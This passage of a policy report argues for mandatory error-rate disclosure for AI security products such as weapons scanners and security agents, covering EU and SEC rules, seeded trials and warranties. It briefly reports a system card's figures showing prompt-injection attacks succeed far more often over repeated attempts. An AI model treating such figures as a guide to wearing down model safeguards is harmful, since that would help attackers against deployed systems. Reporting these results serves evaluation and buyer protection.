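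Most cybersecurity tools also fall outside the high-risk class. The Act treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* applies this exclusion to a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intruders, but it treats cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of energy infrastructure as high-risk. A company could therefore have to declare its camera system's accuracy to a power station but not to a school.

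Under the Act, face recognition software that searches a crowd for people on a watch list is high-risk where the law permits it at all, but software that only confirms a person's identity, for example to unlock a phone, is not. The Act's entry on credit scoring also exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and their wording may change. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

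The Act requires high-risk products to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum and names no metrics. A seller might declare only that its detector is 95% accurate, which reveals little about how many threats it misses when threats are rare. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, sellers should avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but a recital only helps to interpret the law. A European standard on accuracy could settle which figures to report. In a guide for companies, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, listed the standard as still under development.

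Instructions usually come with the product, after the buyer has signed the contract, so buyers should ask for them during the sale.

### System cards and the SEC committee's proposal

AI laboratories publish system cards with most major models. Each card describes the model's abilities and risks, and the tests used to assess them. The practice builds on *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document stating a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

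System cards often include results that a sales brochure would leave out. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that, in an outside company's test, prompt injection attackers succeeded in about 5% of single attempts, about a third of the time when they had ten tries, and nearly two thirds of the time when they had 100. Publishing only the 5% would have been accurate but badly misleading, because a real attacker can keep trying.

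The laboratories still choose most of the tests and write the system cards themselves. The cards follow no common format and can run to more than 100 pages, which makes them hard to compare. They also describe the model, not the security products other companies build with it. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents that ran on the same model but missed very different shares of attack alerts, so a company selling an agent can't use the model's system card in place of testing the agent itself.

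The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee has proposed AI disclosures for companies listed on the stock market. It adopted the proposal on 4 December 2025 with 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). Companies would define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", disclose whether their board oversees its use, and report any material effects of AI on their operations and consumer products.

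The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee found that only 40% of S&P 500 companies disclose anything about AI, although 60% consider it a material risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A required definition of AI would make it harder for a company to put an AI label on hand-written rules. But the committee's proposal doesn't ask for error rates, so a scanner maker could follow it fully without disclosing how many knives its scanner misses.

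The SEC seems unlikely to adopt even this much. Its chair, Paul Atkins, urged the agency to "resist the temptation" to write detailed disclosure rules for every new development. Sherman and Lewin (2025), in *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*, quote his view that investors can rely on the existing rules. Those rules prohibit false statements about AI, as the Nate and Presto cases show, but they do less to help an investor compare two companies that define AI differently.

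### Checking and enforcing a disclosure

A disclosure is useful only if someone can verify it. Public tests like NIST's would let buyers check sellers' figures, if sellers submit the version they sell and repeat the test after major updates.

Buyers can also run seeded trials, in which testers carry weapons through a scanner or stage attacks on a network and record what the product misses. The buyer then knows how many threats there were, which solves the main problem with an ordinary pilot. Government testers have long done this at US airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some airport X-ray machines also insert false images of weapons into pictures of real bags to check whether the operators notice.

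A school buying the imaginary scanner could run 100 trials with planted weapons, using the three types in equal numbers. The contract could let the school cancel if the scanner misses nine or more.

| True miss rate | Chance that the scanner misses nine or more of 100 |
|---|---|
| 4%, as disclosed | 2% |
| 8% | about 40% |
| 15% | 97% |

This rule would rarely fail an honest seller and would nearly always catch a large exaggeration. It would catch fewer small ones, and a scanner that misses twice as many weapons as disclosed would still pass more often than not. At five trials a day, testing would take 20 school days, about the length of a 30-day pilot. For safety, adults should carry harmless replicas with the same metal content while pupils are away, and the police should know about the trials in advance.

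Cybersecurity buyers can test a product more cheaply by replaying recorded attacks or sending staff simulated phishing emails. A buyer of an AI agent can add alerts from known attacks to its queue and count how many the agent closes.

The contract determines what a buyer can do if the product fails. In most US states, a seller's factual statement about goods becomes an enforceable promise, called an express warranty, if it is part of the basis for the deal. But many contracts include a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms, which can exclude promises made in a brochure or sales talk. The buyer should therefore attach the disclosure to the contract and have the seller warrant that the stated rates hold at the stated setting.

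A useful warranty also lets the buyer test the product and publish the results, requires the vendor to give notice of software updates, and allows the buyer to leave with a refund for the unused years. If a school paid $100,000 in advance for four years and left after one, a refund clause would return $75,000, whereas the FTC's order against Evolv would have returned nothing.

Sellers can fairly object that they don't control how a school runs its entrance. The contract should therefore state conditions such as the setting, the distance between people and guard training. The seller should also get a chance to fix a failed installation and repeat the trials. A buyer could then check an explanation like CurvePoint's, that conditions at the school were to blame.

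Some failures will only appear after the sale. When a customer finds a missed weapon or a new cause of false alarms, the seller should tell all its other customers within a fixed time. US medical device manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days, and regulators publish many of the reports. The AI Act will require sellers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the European Commission must publish guidance on this, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Such reports can't establish a miss rate, since most misses go unnoticed, but a school could learn from them that the product missed a knife in another state.

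### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a detector's weaknesses can help attackers. A pupil who learns that a school's scanner misses 9% of short knives might carry one instead of a pistol. The pupil would still have a 91% chance of being caught, but if the scanner missed 42%, disclosure could seriously weaken its deterrent effect. Secrecy also creates a risk, because a school that doesn't know about the weakness has no reason to search bags for knives. A reasonable compromise is to publish error rates for broad types of threat and share details, such as where on the body a knife is hardest to detect, only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. Secrecy offers less protection in cybersecurity because attackers can often buy the product and test it themselves.

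Sellers may also improve their published figures without improving their products. There is good evidence of this from medicine. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that New York's and Pennsylvania's public report cards on death rates after heart bypass surgery led doctors and hospitals to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. A scanner maker could similarly test only the weapons that its scanner finds easily. Reporting separate results for each type of weapon makes this harder, as does letting a laboratory choose the weapons and change them regularly. Seeded trials are even harder to game because the buyer picks the weapons.

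How hard testing is for small sellers depends on the product. Three hundred walks through a scanner at two minutes each take ten hours, which even a start-up can manage. Staging hundreds of realistic attacks on a company network takes skilled testers much longer, so a strict requirement could favour large companies. But a disclosure based on a small sample can still be honest. A small company could state that it had no misses in 60 trials and that the true miss rate could be as high as 5%. The EU already lets smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and free public tests would help them more.

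Many buyers may not read a disclosure. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. A school district spending millions of dollars has more reason to read than someone buying a program for a home computer, and has staff to do it, but a disclosure as long as a system card would probably still go unread.

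Short, comparable labels can change what people buy. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the US made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Many makers of low-fat dressings had already published their fat content, but most makers of fattier ones hadn't. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. This suggests that some buyers hadn't realised that a dressing without a label was usually a fattier one.

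The evidence that disclosure also makes products safer is less certain. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that customers responded to the grades, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader attributed the fall in admissions to the end of a salmonella outbreak that had begun before the grades, and found no evidence that grading had reduced illness. Restaurant grades also had advantages over sellers' disclosures because government inspectors assigned them and customers saw them at the door. No study appears to have measured how disclosure affects purchases of AI security products.

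A seller's most serious objection is that candour may lose it sales. A company that admits to missing 4% of weapons could lose a contract to one that promises to find them all. Economic theory suggests that most sellers would still gain from disclosure if buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose four scanners miss 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% of weapons. If no seller publishes a figure, buyers might assume that each scanner misses the average, about 12%. The best seller gains by publishing its 2%, which raises the average for the remaining three to 15%. The second seller then gains by publishing its 5%, and the third by publishing its 10%, which leaves only the worst silent.

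This reasoning requires buyers to notice missing figures and to trust the published ones. Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the first condition in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Participants with unfavourable information often withheld it, and the other participants weren't suspicious enough of their silence. Honest sellers therefore can't count on buyers to draw the right conclusion by themselves.

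A buyer can change this by refusing to consider any product without a completed disclosure and the right to test it. A single school has little power to insist on this, but its funders have much more. The US Justice Department, for example, could require a disclosure for every school safety grant that pays for a weapons detector.
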